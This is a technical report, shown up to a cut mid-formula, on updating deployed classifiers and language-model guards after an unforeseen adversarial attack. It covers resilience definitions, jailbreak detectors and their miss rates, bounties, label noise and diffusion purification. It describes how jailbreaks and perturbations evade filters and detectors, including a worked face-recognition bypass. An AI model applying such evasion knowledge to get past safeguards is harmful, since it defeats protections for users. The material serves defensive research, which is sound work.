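# Updating a deployed model against a new attack from a few examples

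## The problem and what the defender does not know

Machine-learning models that sort images, filter posts or answer questions can fail on inputs that somebody has altered on purpose. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, and the unaltered original the clean input. Developers build most defences into a model before deploying it. This report is about few-shot updates, the changes a defender makes to a deployed model when an attack that nobody planned for begins to succeed and there are only a handful of attacked inputs to learn from.

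Most of the examples involve image classifiers. CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. StAdv, an attack from 2018, shifts the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that a person still sees the same cat. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that got 91.17% of unaltered test images right but only 2.08% under StAdv, although its training had included a defence against a different attack.

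In text, one example is a filter that blocks harmful posts on a social network. A user replaces letters with digits and breaks up words until the filter lets the post through, though people can still understand it. In a jailbreak, an attacker similarly rewrites a request that a language model should refuse until the model answers it. In *Position*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) name both cases, along with face authentication, as ones where a defender should expect some attacks to get through and plan for the repair.

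### The attack space and adversarial training

A threat model states what the attacker knows and which alterations the attacker can make. The alterations have a mathematical form, the attack space, which is a function T that assigns to each clean input x the set T(x) of altered inputs the attacker can make from it. A common choice is the L2 ball of radius 0.5:

T(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ 0.5}

The distance ‖x′ − x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.5 can change every value by about 0.009, a little more than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, or change a single value by 0.5. Many harmless-looking changes lie outside the ball. For example, shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel usually exceeds the limit, because almost every value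 changes at once. Text has no comparable formula, since T(x) would have to contain every rewording that keeps the meaning of x.

The attacker looks for the point in T(x) where the model does worst. Finding that exact point is infeasible, so attackers and researchers approximate it, often with projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly takes a small step that raises the model's error, returning to T(x) whenever a step leads outside it.

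Adversarial training turns this search into a defence. In the form that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, give, with the notation matched to T(x), the defender solves

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in T(x) of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, y is the correct label, ℓ is a loss that grows as the answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. For each training image, the defender runs the attack to find a damaging x′, then adjusts the weights so that the model also answers y on x′.

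The formula requires the attack space T, the label y and the clean input x, but when an attack is new, the defender may not know one or more of them.

| Missing | What the defender cannot compute | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| T | The inner maximum, on any image | The loss at attacked inputs already collected, if they have labels |
| y | The loss ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) and its gradient | The gap between the outputs f_θ(x′) and f_θ(x), if x is at hand |
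| x | The set T(x), the alteration x′ − x, and any penalty on the gap between f_θ(x′) and f_θ(x) | The loss at x′ itself, if it has a label |

The defender usually still has the original training data, which contain the clean inputs x and their labels y but no information about the new attack T. The attacked inputs that arrive in service show the results of T, but they come without labels or the original clean inputs. Much of the research on few-shot updates is an attempt to use these two incomplete datasets together in place of a complete one.

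### Why preparing for every attack has fallen short

The defender could instead put every plausible attack into T before the model is deployed. Early results were poor. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) assembled a varied set of attacks on image models, four of them new, and found that the defences of the time gave little robustness to attacks absent from training.

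Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, compared the attack space used in training with the one the attacker really has. If the attacker's space lies inside the training space, the worst-case loss over the training space is an upper bound on the loss the attacker can cause. If the attacker's space is strictly larger, the same loss is only a lower bound, and the true worst-case loss may lie far above it. They proposed penalizing how far the model's internal features move when an input varies within the training space. This helps to the extent that the features also stay stable in the larger space, which the defender has to assume.

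The most quoted number on this question comes from *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a CIFAR-10 benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. The 2024 position paper cites the result as 3.30% robustness for the best defence on its worst attack. This score is the model's robust accuracy (its share of correct answers on attacked inputs) as a percentage of the accuracy of a reference network trained on exactly that attack. If the reference network reaches 60%, a score of 3.30 means that the defended model gets about 2% right. Even if the reference network were perfect, the defended model's accuracy would be only 3.30%, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

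The best average score in the benchmark was 67.76, but a model can average reasonably well across 180 attacks and still fail badly against one of them. The usual ways of improving a model did little to fix this. In further tests by Dai and colleagues, adding a million synthetic training images raised the average score but barely changed the worst case. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, and they traced that drop to elastic distortions, which bend the image.

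The 3.30 is best read as a 2023 result that does not measure the models of 2026, though later work has neither replaced nor improved on it in the sources cited here. In December 2025, the public leaderboard, MultiRobustBench, still described the same nine attack types and 20 strengths. Wang and colleagues ran their own method on the benchmark and published average scores between 51.89 and 61.87, depending on the network, but no worst-case score. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature synthesis, ranks worst-case robustness to several attacks first among the field's open gaps, but its evidence is the 2023 benchmark.

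Newer experiments by Dai and colleagues (2025) support the same conclusion using a different measure, which counts an image as correct only if the model withstands all 12 attacks on it. A network adversarially trained only on L2 attacks was correct on 0.10% of images by this measure. Their best variant, which added random noise and a penalty to the training, reached 8.36%.

A defender can still make a model more robust to an unknown attack before it appears. On a narrower set of attacks, a similar penalty raised the L2-trained network's accuracy under StAdv from 2.08% to 48.23%, though the network had not been trained on StAdv. Clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, fell by less than two points, and training time roughly doubled, from about 8.7 to 17.2 hours.

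Even when the defender knows every attack, training on all of them together is slow, and the result is mediocre. Dai and colleagues trained a network from scratch on the worst of four attacks for each image. This took 61 hours, and the finished model withstood all four attacks on 37.44% of images. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a network (trained an existing one further) against 21 attacks, choosing one attack per step. This took about 40 minutes, compared with about 13 hours for methods that use all 21 at every step. Average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was near 52% either way.

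Even when training takes less compute, defending against one attack can still weaken the defence against another. When Wang's group fine-tuned a robust model briefly against one attack after another, the losses in accuracy across all the attacks outweighed the gains, and training against weather effects or textures often weakened the defence against small pixel changes. Training against more attacks also helps only with attacks that somebody has already described.

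### Recovery as part of the goal

In the usual formal account of robustness, the defender trains a model, the attacker attacks it, and the defender loses if the error passes a threshold. Dai and colleagues object in their position paper that a real defender can change the model after seeing some of the attack. They propose a second goal alongside robustness, called adversarial resilience, which is the ability to recover quickly from a new attack while keeping earlier robustness and clean accuracy.

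Their definition adds time. Let K(t) be the collection of attack spaces the attacker can use at time t. It only grows, because an attacker who has found a method keeps it. Let M_t be the model in service at time t, and L(M, K) its error under the attacks in K. A new attack enters the collection at time t′. The defence is resilient if it meets four conditions:

1. **Old attacks.** The model in service at t′ keeps its error under all earlier attacks at or below δ_k.
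2. **The new attack on arrival.** Before any update, the same model's error with the new attack included is at most δ_u, a looser tolerance than δ_k or at best equal to it.
3. **Recovery.** By t′ + Δt an updated model has brought the error under old and new attacks together down to δ_k.
4. **Clean inputs.** At every moment the error on unaltered inputs is at most δ_c.

As an invented example, the tolerances δ_k, δ_u and δ_c could be 40%, 70% and 15%, with a response window Δt of one day. The L2-trained network from the 2025 experiments errs on about 30% of images under L2 attacks, which is within the 40% tolerance. When StAdv arrives, it errs on 98% and fails the second condition. The version with the penalty errs on at most 69%, even if the attacker can pick the worst of four attacks for each image. It meets the second condition, and the defender then has a day to bring its error below 40%.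 Resilience in this sense still requires preparation, because the model must meet the second condition before it has learned anything about the new attack.

Dai and colleagues let L combine several attacks by taking an average, a worst case, or a worst case over attacks applied one on top of another. They think the last two are more realistic for security, since an attacker will keep using whatever works. The choice matters because an average and a worst case can differ greatly, as with the benchmark scores of 67.76 and 3.30.

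By definition, Δt starts when the attacker acquires the attack, so a defender who takes six hours to notice has already used six hours of it. Labelling examples uses up more of the same window. During that time, the defender receives the attacker's inputs but no description of the method. The position paper leaves open which assumptions would make resilience achievable. Besides the missing labels and clean inputs, it raises concerns about poisoning, in which attackers plant examples to spoil the update, and forgetting, in which the update weakens earlier defences.

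They also define a simpler, tractable problem called continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender learns the attack's formula, T, some time after deployment. The defender can then run the new attack on the training data, where every clean input has its label, so the whole adversarial training objective can be computed again. The update does not use inputs received in service, so an attacker cannot poison it through them.

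As long as the attacker has an attack that the defender does not know, only the loose tolerance δ_u applies, with no time limit. The window Δt opens when the defender learns the formula. A defence could therefore meet these conditions while an attack went unnoticed for months, provided the error stayed under δ_u. The 2025 restatement by Dai and colleagues keeps the two tolerances and the window but has no separate tolerance for clean inputs, although their experiments track clean accuracy.

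The simpler problem describes well the cases where a research group publishes a new attack or a company's own security team finds one, because the defender then has the method. If an attacker finds a method and keeps it private, the defender has only its results.

### Three levels of knowledge

The defender's options therefore depend on whether they have the attack's formula, labelled attacked examples, or unlabelled attacked inputs.

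Suppose a face-recognition system controls the doors of an office, answering each camera picture with an employee's name or "unknown". An outsider discovers that the system takes him for a particular employee when he holds a small lamp to one side, which brightens the picture gradually from one edge to the other. To a guard, this looks like uneven light. But on an evenly grey picture of 112 by 112 pixels, a ramp that adds 30% brightness at the far edge amounts to an L2 distance of about 17. That is more than thirty times the radius of the ball defined earlier, so a model trained on that ball has no guarantee against this attack.

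Suppose the guards seize the lamp and the engineers work out a formula for its effect. They can write the attack as x′ = x · (1 + a·g), where g rises from 0 at one edge of the picture to 1 at the opposite edge, in any direction, and the strength a runs from 0 to 0.3. This formula defines T(x). The engineers take their training photographs of employees and strangers, search for the strength and direction that do the most damage to each, and train on the results. They don't need any pictures of the intruder, but they still have to finish within the response window without losing the earlier defences.

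**Labelled attacked examples.** Suppose nobody has found the lamp, but staff have compared the door log with the security video and found eight entries under a wrong name. They label each picture "unknown". The defender can compute the loss at these eight points and train on them, but cannot search for worse ones. All eight pictures show the same man, lit from the same side. A model could fit them equally well by learning to reject this man's face or by learning to ignore the ramp of light. If it only learns to reject his face, it will admit his accomplice the next evening with the lamp in the other hand. The pictures also don't show how strong the lamp can get, and the defender has no clean picture of the man for comparison unless he once stood at the door without the lamp.

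**Unlabelled attacked inputs.** Before the staff have checked anything, the defender has only the log, say 10,000 pictures with the eight attacked ones somewhere among them, and cannot compute a loss against correct labels. The system's own answers will be right for most pictures, but for those eight they give the employee's name, so using those answers as training labels would teach the model to admit the intruder more confidently. The position paper suggests looking for an objective that needs no labels, having people label a few suspicious inputs, or using a generative model to estimate the clean input. Dai and colleagues add that any detector or generative model used for this must itself withstand attack.

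A defender will often go through these levels in reverse, starting with the raw log, then getting a few checked pictures and perhaps eventually the lamp. Each step lets the defender compute more of the training objective but uses up part of Δt, during which the attack still opens the door. An update from eight pictures could be in place the same night, but the model may have learned to recognize the man in them instead of the lamp's light.

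## Noticing a new attack and labelling the first examples

In the office with the lamp, staff had to find eight pictures in a log of 10,000 before anyone could train on them. Larger services spread this search over several channels. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response in its report on the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3. The channels differ in speed and error rate, and someone still has to decide which of the inputs they turn up are attacks.

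### What an hour of delay costs

Suppose an attacker makes 200 attempts an hour and 40% succeed, or 80 an hour. If the defender takes 24 hours to deploy an update, 1,920 attempts succeed in that time, compared with 160 if the update takes 2 hours.

Suppose 18 of the 24 hours pass before anyone notices the attack, labelling takes 4 and training takes 2. Halving the training time would prevent 80 successful attacks, while halving the time to notice would prevent 720.

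A quick, rough update can also let fewer attacks through than a slow, careful one. At 200 attempts an hour, a rough update that cuts the success rate from 40% to 10% after 2 hours allows 600 successes in the first day. A careful update that stops the attack completely at hour 24 allows 1,920. With the rough update, the total would take 90 hours to reach 1,920, provided the attacker doesn't change the method.

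### Ten attacks in a million inputs

An automatic detector is the fastest channel because it can score every input on arrival. But attacks are rare, so most of its flags can be false alarms. If 1,000,000 inputs include 10 attacks, a detector that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other inputs raises about 10,000 false alarms. Only 9 of its roughly 10,009 flags are real attacks. The table gives the same calculation for lower false-alarm rates, assuming that a reviewer needs two minutes for each flag.

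| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% | 334 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 34 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8.3% | 3.6 hours |

The table is generous because it shows the detector catching nine attacks at every setting, when in practice a stricter threshold also misses more attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured this for four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, using four models and 12 families of published jailbreaks. With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families. The attackers did not try to evade the detectors.

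The false-alarm rate is also hard to know in advance. For one detector, MTK, Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of prompts from a curated research collection would raise an alarm. On prompts from real users, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on real-user prompts removed most of the excess false alarms, but the detector then caught fewer attacks. They checked the rates on sets of 500 prompts, so a single false alarm counts as 0.2%. Confirming a rate of 0.01% would take tens of thousands of harmless prompts.

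Prompts from one attack family often get similar scores, so a small change in the threshold can take the detector from catching very few of them to catching nearly all. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of one family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%. A defender who sees no flags from a new attack may therefore need only a slightly higher false-alarm rate to detect it.

### Why a detector misses an unfamiliar attack

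A detector trained on known attacks learns whatever separates them from ordinary inputs in its training data. If most known jailbreaks open with a role-play story, the detector can identify most of them by the wording of such stories, without learning a more general sign of an attack. It may then miss a new jailbreak that instead adds a string of odd characters to a request.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime* on about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and retrained it every week on its own labels. It caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. They then tried two automated attacks absent from the collection, AutoDAN and GCG. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer, the detector caught 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG,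 while a slower check of the model's answers after the fact caught 51% and 79%.

Image detectors show a similar drop. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) studied adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene. They trained detectors on clean photographs and photographs with one of ten patches, then tested them on the other nine. The best detector was about 99% accurate on patches it had seen in training. On new patches, the best averages were 79.9% and 76.9% on two photo collections, and the types of classifier that had done best on familiar patches lost the most accuracy on new ones. A developer who chooses a detector by its score on known attacks may therefore choose the wrong one. Accuracy also combines missed attacks with false alarms. If the error rate were the same for clean and patched photographs, about one clean photograph in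 five would raise an alarm.

A detector can perform much worse on a new attack that differs greatly from those it was trained on. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained on a single attack had a macro-F1 score of 99.25% on closely related attacks but 84.39% on a dissimilar one. Macro-F1 reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, and gives clean and attacked images equal weight.

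*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports the most favourable result. Its new method, trained on two image attacks, caught 98% to 100% of examples of four others. In the same comparison, one rival method caught 51% of one unfamiliar attack and another caught 15% of a different one. The new method's published accuracy and precision are consistent with a test set in which about half the images were attacked, and they imply false alarms on roughly 5% to 11% of clean images. At those rates, a service with a million inputs would have at least 50,000 false alarms to sort through, so rare attacks would still be hard to find even with a detector that recognizes unfamiliar ones.

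### Watching for a change in the attacks

Instead of judging each input alone, a defender can ask whether a run of attacks still looks like anything known. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, built a monitor on this idea. For each known attack method k, it measures how far a prompt's internal representation lies from examples of that method. It converts the distance into a value p_k(x), roughly the share of held-out examples from method k that lie at least as far away. A small p_k(x) means that method k explains the prompt badly. The monitor then computes

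C = min over k of [ average of −log p_k(x) over the last 10 prompts ]

The minimum selects the known method that fits best, so C is large when even that method fits badly. The monitor raises an alarm when C stays above a threshold for three steps in a row. A switch from one known attack to another should usually not raise an alarm, because some known method still fits the recent prompts.

Qian and colleagues used 11 attack methods and held each one out in turn as the unknown. In streams of 1,000 prompts that changed to the unknown method halfway, the monitor detected 45.8% of the changes. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams without a change. Both tended to miss new methods that were close to a known one.

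These streams contained only attack prompts, so another detector would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic. They also included 500 prompts that used the new method, far more than the handful a defender has at the start. The first monitor uses the latest 12 prompts for each decision. At ten attacks per million inputs, collecting 12 would take 1.2 million inputs.

A detector can learn to catch a missed attack from examples, though it sometimes then catches fewer attacks of other kinds. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of these with prompts resembling an attack family it had missed. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the target family from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the others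 from 47.2% to 9.5%.

### Reports, bounties and later review

Whether users report an attack depends on who sees the result. Readers of a social network can report an abusive post that slipped past the filter. An employee can complain that the door log wrongly shows her entering at three in the morning. A jailbreak usually happens in a private conversation where the attacker is the only human, so a report may not come until someone publishes the method or misuses the answer. The defender may also receive a description or a screenshot instead of the exact input, and then has to reconstruct the attack. Anthropic has invited people to report jailbreaks by email and asks for enough detail to work with.

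Bug bounties pay outsiders to look for attacks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a reward of up to $25,000 for a verified jailbreak that worked across many topics on an unreleased system. Attacks found this way don't harm users, since the system is not yet in service, but the search ends before the attacks covered in this report begin.

OpenAI's public safety bounty covers deployed products but excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in periodic private campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). The bounty accepts reports of text that hijacks an AI agent if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. This rule excludes flukes, but it would also exclude an attack that works on 40% of attempts, which would succeed 80 times an hour at 200 attempts an hour.

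Reviewing outputs later can find attacks that nobody reported. Piet and colleagues did this with a large public collection of chats. They generated an answer to each prompt, used an automatic filter to flag harmful answers, and read all 1,200 flagged prompts by hand. They found 54 jailbreaks, or 4.5% of the prompts they read. This is far better than the 0.09% calculated above, partly because jailbreaks were more common, at roughly 27 in 10,000 chats. This kind of review happens after the answer has gone out, and it misses any attack whose output the filter doesn't flag.

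### Deciding what the label is

A flagged input becomes a training example only once somebody labels it, and how hard that is depends on the task. A person can see at once that a slightly distorted picture shows a cat, but may not be able to tell that anyone altered it. At the office door, only somebody who knows the employees can supply the label. A jailbreak's strange wording may be obvious, but judging whether the answer would really help somebody do harm can require an expert.

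Labels also depend on how the attack is defined. Piet and colleagues used one public dataset with 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks. They wanted only those that work with any harmful request, and found 938. Many of the others were role-play stories written for a single purpose. Labelling these as jailbreaks would have been wrong under the narrower definition, though not necessarily under the original one.

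*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that expert labelling is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an automatic judge to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded. These judges can disagree about the same answer. In *JailMeter* (2026), the judge from HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark, agreed with the reference labels 79.70% of the time. It found 80.82% of the successful jailbreaks, but only 52.68% of the answers it marked as successful were successful according to the reference labels. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that a HarmBench judge had marked as harmful, and only 3 met their stricter test of giving usable help.

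These judges label the answer, while a guard (a separate classifier that blocks harmful inputs or outputs) may need a label for the prompt. A jailbreak that the model refuses is still an attack and can be a useful example. A defender who keeps only the prompts labelled successful by a judge will lose such examples and may also collect prompts that involved no attack.

### What wrong labels do to ten examples

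In a training set of 10,000, one wrong label contributes 0.01% of the average loss. In a set of ten it contributes 10%. Suppose a guard receives ten near-identical jailbreaks, k of them wrongly labelled harmless, and gives all ten the same probability p of being an attack. The average loss in standard training is

−(1/10) · [ (10 − k) · log p + k · log(1 − p) ]

If k of the ten attack examples are wrongly labelled as harmless, the training loss is smallest when the model gives the attack a probability of p = (10 − k)/10. Training therefore pushes p towards 1 when all the labels are correct, but towards 0.8 when two are wrong. At 0.8, a guard that blocks everything above 0.5 still stops the attack, but one with a threshold of 0.9, set high to avoid false alarms, lets every copy through. A more flexible model may instead fit each label separately and learn to admit inputs that resemble the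 two mislabelled examples.

The opposite error affects ordinary users. If a labeller marks a harmless question about medicine doses as an attack, the guard may learn to block similar questions. If one ordinary input in a thousand is similar enough to be blocked, that single label adds about 1,000 false alarms per million ordinary inputs.

Even careful labelling leaves a fair chance of a mistake. If each label is right with probability 95%, independently of the rest, all ten are right only 60% of the time. Having two people label each example and dropping the disagreements removes one example on average and raises the chance that all the remaining labels are right to about 97%. If the second reading takes 15 minutes, the attack can succeed 20 more times in that period at the rate used above. Two people may well make the same mistake on a hard case, so the real gain in accuracy is probably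 smaller.

The closest experimental evidence comes from somewhat larger sets of labelled examples. When Piet and colleagues gave their detector one week of human-labelled data and let it label the rest, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. It caught 99.8% when humans labelled all the data. Starting with a full month of human-labelled data removed the gap. But even the one-week set contained about seventy jailbreaks from one source, and the later attacks changed gradually, so the drop in detection could be much larger with ten examples of a sudden new attack.

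### Where published methods start the clock

Most published update methods begin after someone has noticed the attack and labelled the first examples. CeTaD and CAD, two methods for updating image classifiers, start from a few attacked images with correct labels. In the 24-hour example, those labels are ready at hour 22, so the reported update time for such a method would cover only the last 2 hours and 160 of the 1,920 successful attacks. The response window that Dai and colleagues define covers all 24 hours.

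Piet and colleagues' detector needs no human labels after the first month, which removes the labelling delay, but it retrains only once a week. If a jailbreak that gets past the detector appears just after one retraining, seven days pass before the next. At 80 successes an hour, the jailbreak would succeed 13,440 times in that week, and the detector would have labelled the prompts it missed as harmless.

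## Working without labels or clean inputs

A defender who has only the unchecked log from the office door has neither correct labels nor clean copies of the attacked pictures. Researchers have tried two ways to work without them. Purification uses a model that generates realistic images to estimate the clean input behind a possibly attacked one. Test-time adaptation updates the classifier on the unlabelled inputs it receives in service, using a quantity computed from its own outputs. Neither method needs human labels, so the defender could start using either as soon as they suspect an attack.

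### Searching for the nearest generated image

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, contains a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. Training adjusts G until its images resemble the real ones in the training set. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a generator on unaltered images and used it to replace each input before classification. When an input x′ arrives, the method looks for the z whose image is closest to it:

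z* = argmin over z of ‖G(z) − x′‖₂²

The classifier then receives x̂ = G(z*) instead of x′. A single search can get stuck at a poor match, so the method starts from several random values of z, takes a fixed number of gradient steps from each, and keeps the best result.

The generator can only produce images like those in its training data. If the attack has moved x′ away from such images, the closest image to x′ that the generator can make should lack most of the alteration. The defender needs only clean training images, not the attack's formula or any attacked examples.

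This works only if G can closely reproduce every ordinary input. Otherwise x̂ will differ from the clean image even without an attack, and the classifier will make new mistakes. Samangouei and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small greyscale images of handwritten digits and clothing. Colour photographs vary far more, so a generator that can reproduce them is much harder to train.

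### Adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which replaces the search with a diffusion model. Developers train such a model to remove random noise from images in many small steps. DiffPure first adds noise to the input:

x(t*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · ε

Here ε is random Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen noise level t* rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step to produce x̂.

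*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used a noise schedule of 1,000 steps. After 100 steps, √α is about 0.95 and √(1 − α) is about 0.32. Diffusion models usually represent pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, where a common attack limit of 8/255 (on the scale from 0 to 1) becomes about 0.06. The typical noise is therefore about five times as large as the biggest change the attacker can make to a pixel value. The noise hides the attacker's fine pattern but leaves broad features visible, such as the outline of a cat. The diffusion model then fills in new detail based on the clean images it was trained on.

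Too much noise also hides the cat. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily closer together, but the noise also removes what distinguishes one class from another. According to *LightPure* (2024), purification needs only 7.5% to 15% of the full noise schedule, depending on the dataset. Lee and Kim found that clean accuracy fell steadily as they increased the noise from 30 steps to 300. They point out that developers train diffusion models without attacked examples, so there is generally no proper way to validate the settings. A defender facing a new attack has the same difficulty choosing t*.

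Nie and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the error in x̂, which holds with a chosen probability:

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖₂ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · S

γ grows with t*, C depends on the number of pixel values and the chosen probability, and S is an upper limit on the size of the diffusion model's corrections. Without noise, γ is 0 and x̂ is the same as x′, so the bound equals the size of the attack. Adding noise only raises the bound. For a CIFAR-10 image with 100 steps and a probability of 95%, the middle term alone is about 27. On the same scale, an attack at the edge of the L2 ball described earlier has size 1. The theorem therefore limits how far x̂ can be from the clean image, but doesn't show that x̂ is closer to it than x′ was.

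In the first experiments, Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy up to 5.44 points above adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10, and up to 36 points above them on attacks those models had not trained on. But an attacker who knows about the purifier has to compute gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used a numerical method to get around this. Lee and Kim instead attacked a chain with fewer steps, whose gradients they could compute directly. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.38% to 46.84%, and that of GDMP, a similar method, from 75.59% to 24.06%.

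This supports Dai and colleagues' condition that any generative model used in the defence must itself withstand attack. But the lower figures come from attacks designed against the purifier. Inputs that a defender collected before installing a purifier are easier to handle, because the attacker designed them to fool only the classifier. A purifier may therefore work much better on a log of old attacks than on new attacks that arrive over the next month.

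### Dependence on matching data

A generative model also has to suit the images it purifies. In *Rapid Plug-in Defenders*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested DiffPure against StAdv on CIFAR-10 with two diffusion models, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on ImageNet, a much larger collection of everyday photographs.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under StAdv |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.75% | 0.00% |
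| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 diffusion model | 87.50% | 71.88% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet diffusion model | 91.41% | 0.59% |

The ImageNet model gave almost no protection, although its clean accuracy was higher. A defender who had only clean images to test on would have picked it. Perhaps the model changed the small CIFAR-10 images so little that it left both the picture and the attack intact, but the accuracy figures can't confirm that. The comparison covers one dataset and one attack, so other mismatches could do less damage.

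Wu and colleagues point out that training a diffusion model for a specific field takes a lot of time and data. The defender of a specialized service, such as one that reads medical scans, would probably need to train the purifier before any attack, because there would be too little time to train it afterwards.

Even a well-matched purifier might not help at the office door. The lamp's light changes gradually across the whole face, so enough noise to hide that change would probably hide the face too. And if the training photographs include people near a window, the diffusion model will treat light from one side as normal. Purification works better on alterations that clean images rarely contain.

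### From the estimate to a perturbation and a label

The estimate x̂ gives the defender two things that were missing. The difference x′ − x̂ is an estimate of what the attacker changed, and the classifier's answer on x̂ is a provisional label. Errors in x̂ affect them differently. If e = x̂ − x is the error in the estimated clean input, then

x′ − x̂ = (x′ − x) − e

The whole error goes into the estimated perturbation. The provisional label changes only if the error moves x̂ into another class.

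Suppose an attack on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and x̂ has an error of length 2 in an unrelated direction. That error is typically about 0.036 for each of the 3,072 pixel values, or nine of the 255 steps in an image file. It would look like slight grain, and the classifier could easily still label the image correctly. But the estimated perturbation has a length of √(0.5² + 2²), or about 2.06, and 94% of its squared length is error. A purifier can therefore lead to correct labels while revealing almost nothing about the attack.

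Averaging can help if the attacker adds the same pattern to every image. With ten images and unrelated errors, averaging reduces the error from 2 to about 0.63, which is still larger than the attack itself. Most attacks compute a different pattern for each image, so averaging cancels the attack too. Purifiers also make systematic mistakes. If a purifier smooths away fur, the estimated perturbation for every cat will contain fur, and a model trained on those estimates would be trained partly on the purifier's mistakes.

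The robust accuracy after purification is the share of provisional labels that are correct. DiffPure reached 71.88% with matching data, so about three labels in ten would be wrong. If the errors were independent, all ten labels would be right about 4% of the time, compared with 60% for the careful human labeller in the earlier example. But the errors may be related, because purification can leave enough of ten similar attacks to produce the same wrong answer each time.

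The defender can compare the classifier's predictions on x′ and x̂ and treat a difference as a sign of attack. But DiffPure with matching data reduced clean accuracy from 93.75% to 87.50%, so it must have changed the prediction on at least 6.25% of clean images. Among a million inputs with ten attacks, that would be at least 62,500 false alarms. The comparison is more useful on inputs that another channel has already flagged.

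Because DiffPure adds random noise, each run can give a different x̂. DensePure, a related method that Wu and colleagues describe, runs the denoising several times and takes a majority vote over the resulting labels. Voting reduces errors caused by an unlucky draw of noise, but not errors that recur on every run. The defender can also use evenly split votes to choose which inputs a person should look at first.

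### Recovering the perturbation directly

Some methods try to undo the perturbation by searching for a small correction to the image, without generating a new one. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao et al., 2021) does this using a contrastive loss, which is low when altered copies of the same picture, such as two different crops, have similar internal features and pictures of different things have dissimilar ones. The idea is that an attack on the classifier also disturbs these similarities.

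The method needs neither a label nor a clean copy of the input. It takes 40 gradient steps to find a correction δ that lowers the contrastive loss, then classifies x′ + δ. The negative of δ is an estimate of what the attacker added.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. The original paper reported a robust accuracy of 63.83% against attacks computed without the correction step. When Croce and colleagues attacked the classifier and the correction together, accuracy fell to 58.4%, slightly below the 59.4% of the classifier alone. They had to use smaller batches of images than the original paper did, which may have weakened the method a little.

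Even a clear gain in accuracy would be weak evidence that the method had recovered the attacker's change, because many corrections can move an image back into the right class, and most of them don't resemble the reverse of the perturbation. To test the estimate δ, a researcher has to compare it with an alteration whose exact form is known.

### Reducing the model's uncertainty

Test-time adaptation leaves the input as it is and changes the model. Many methods do this by minimizing entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes:

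H(p) = −Σ p_k · log p_k

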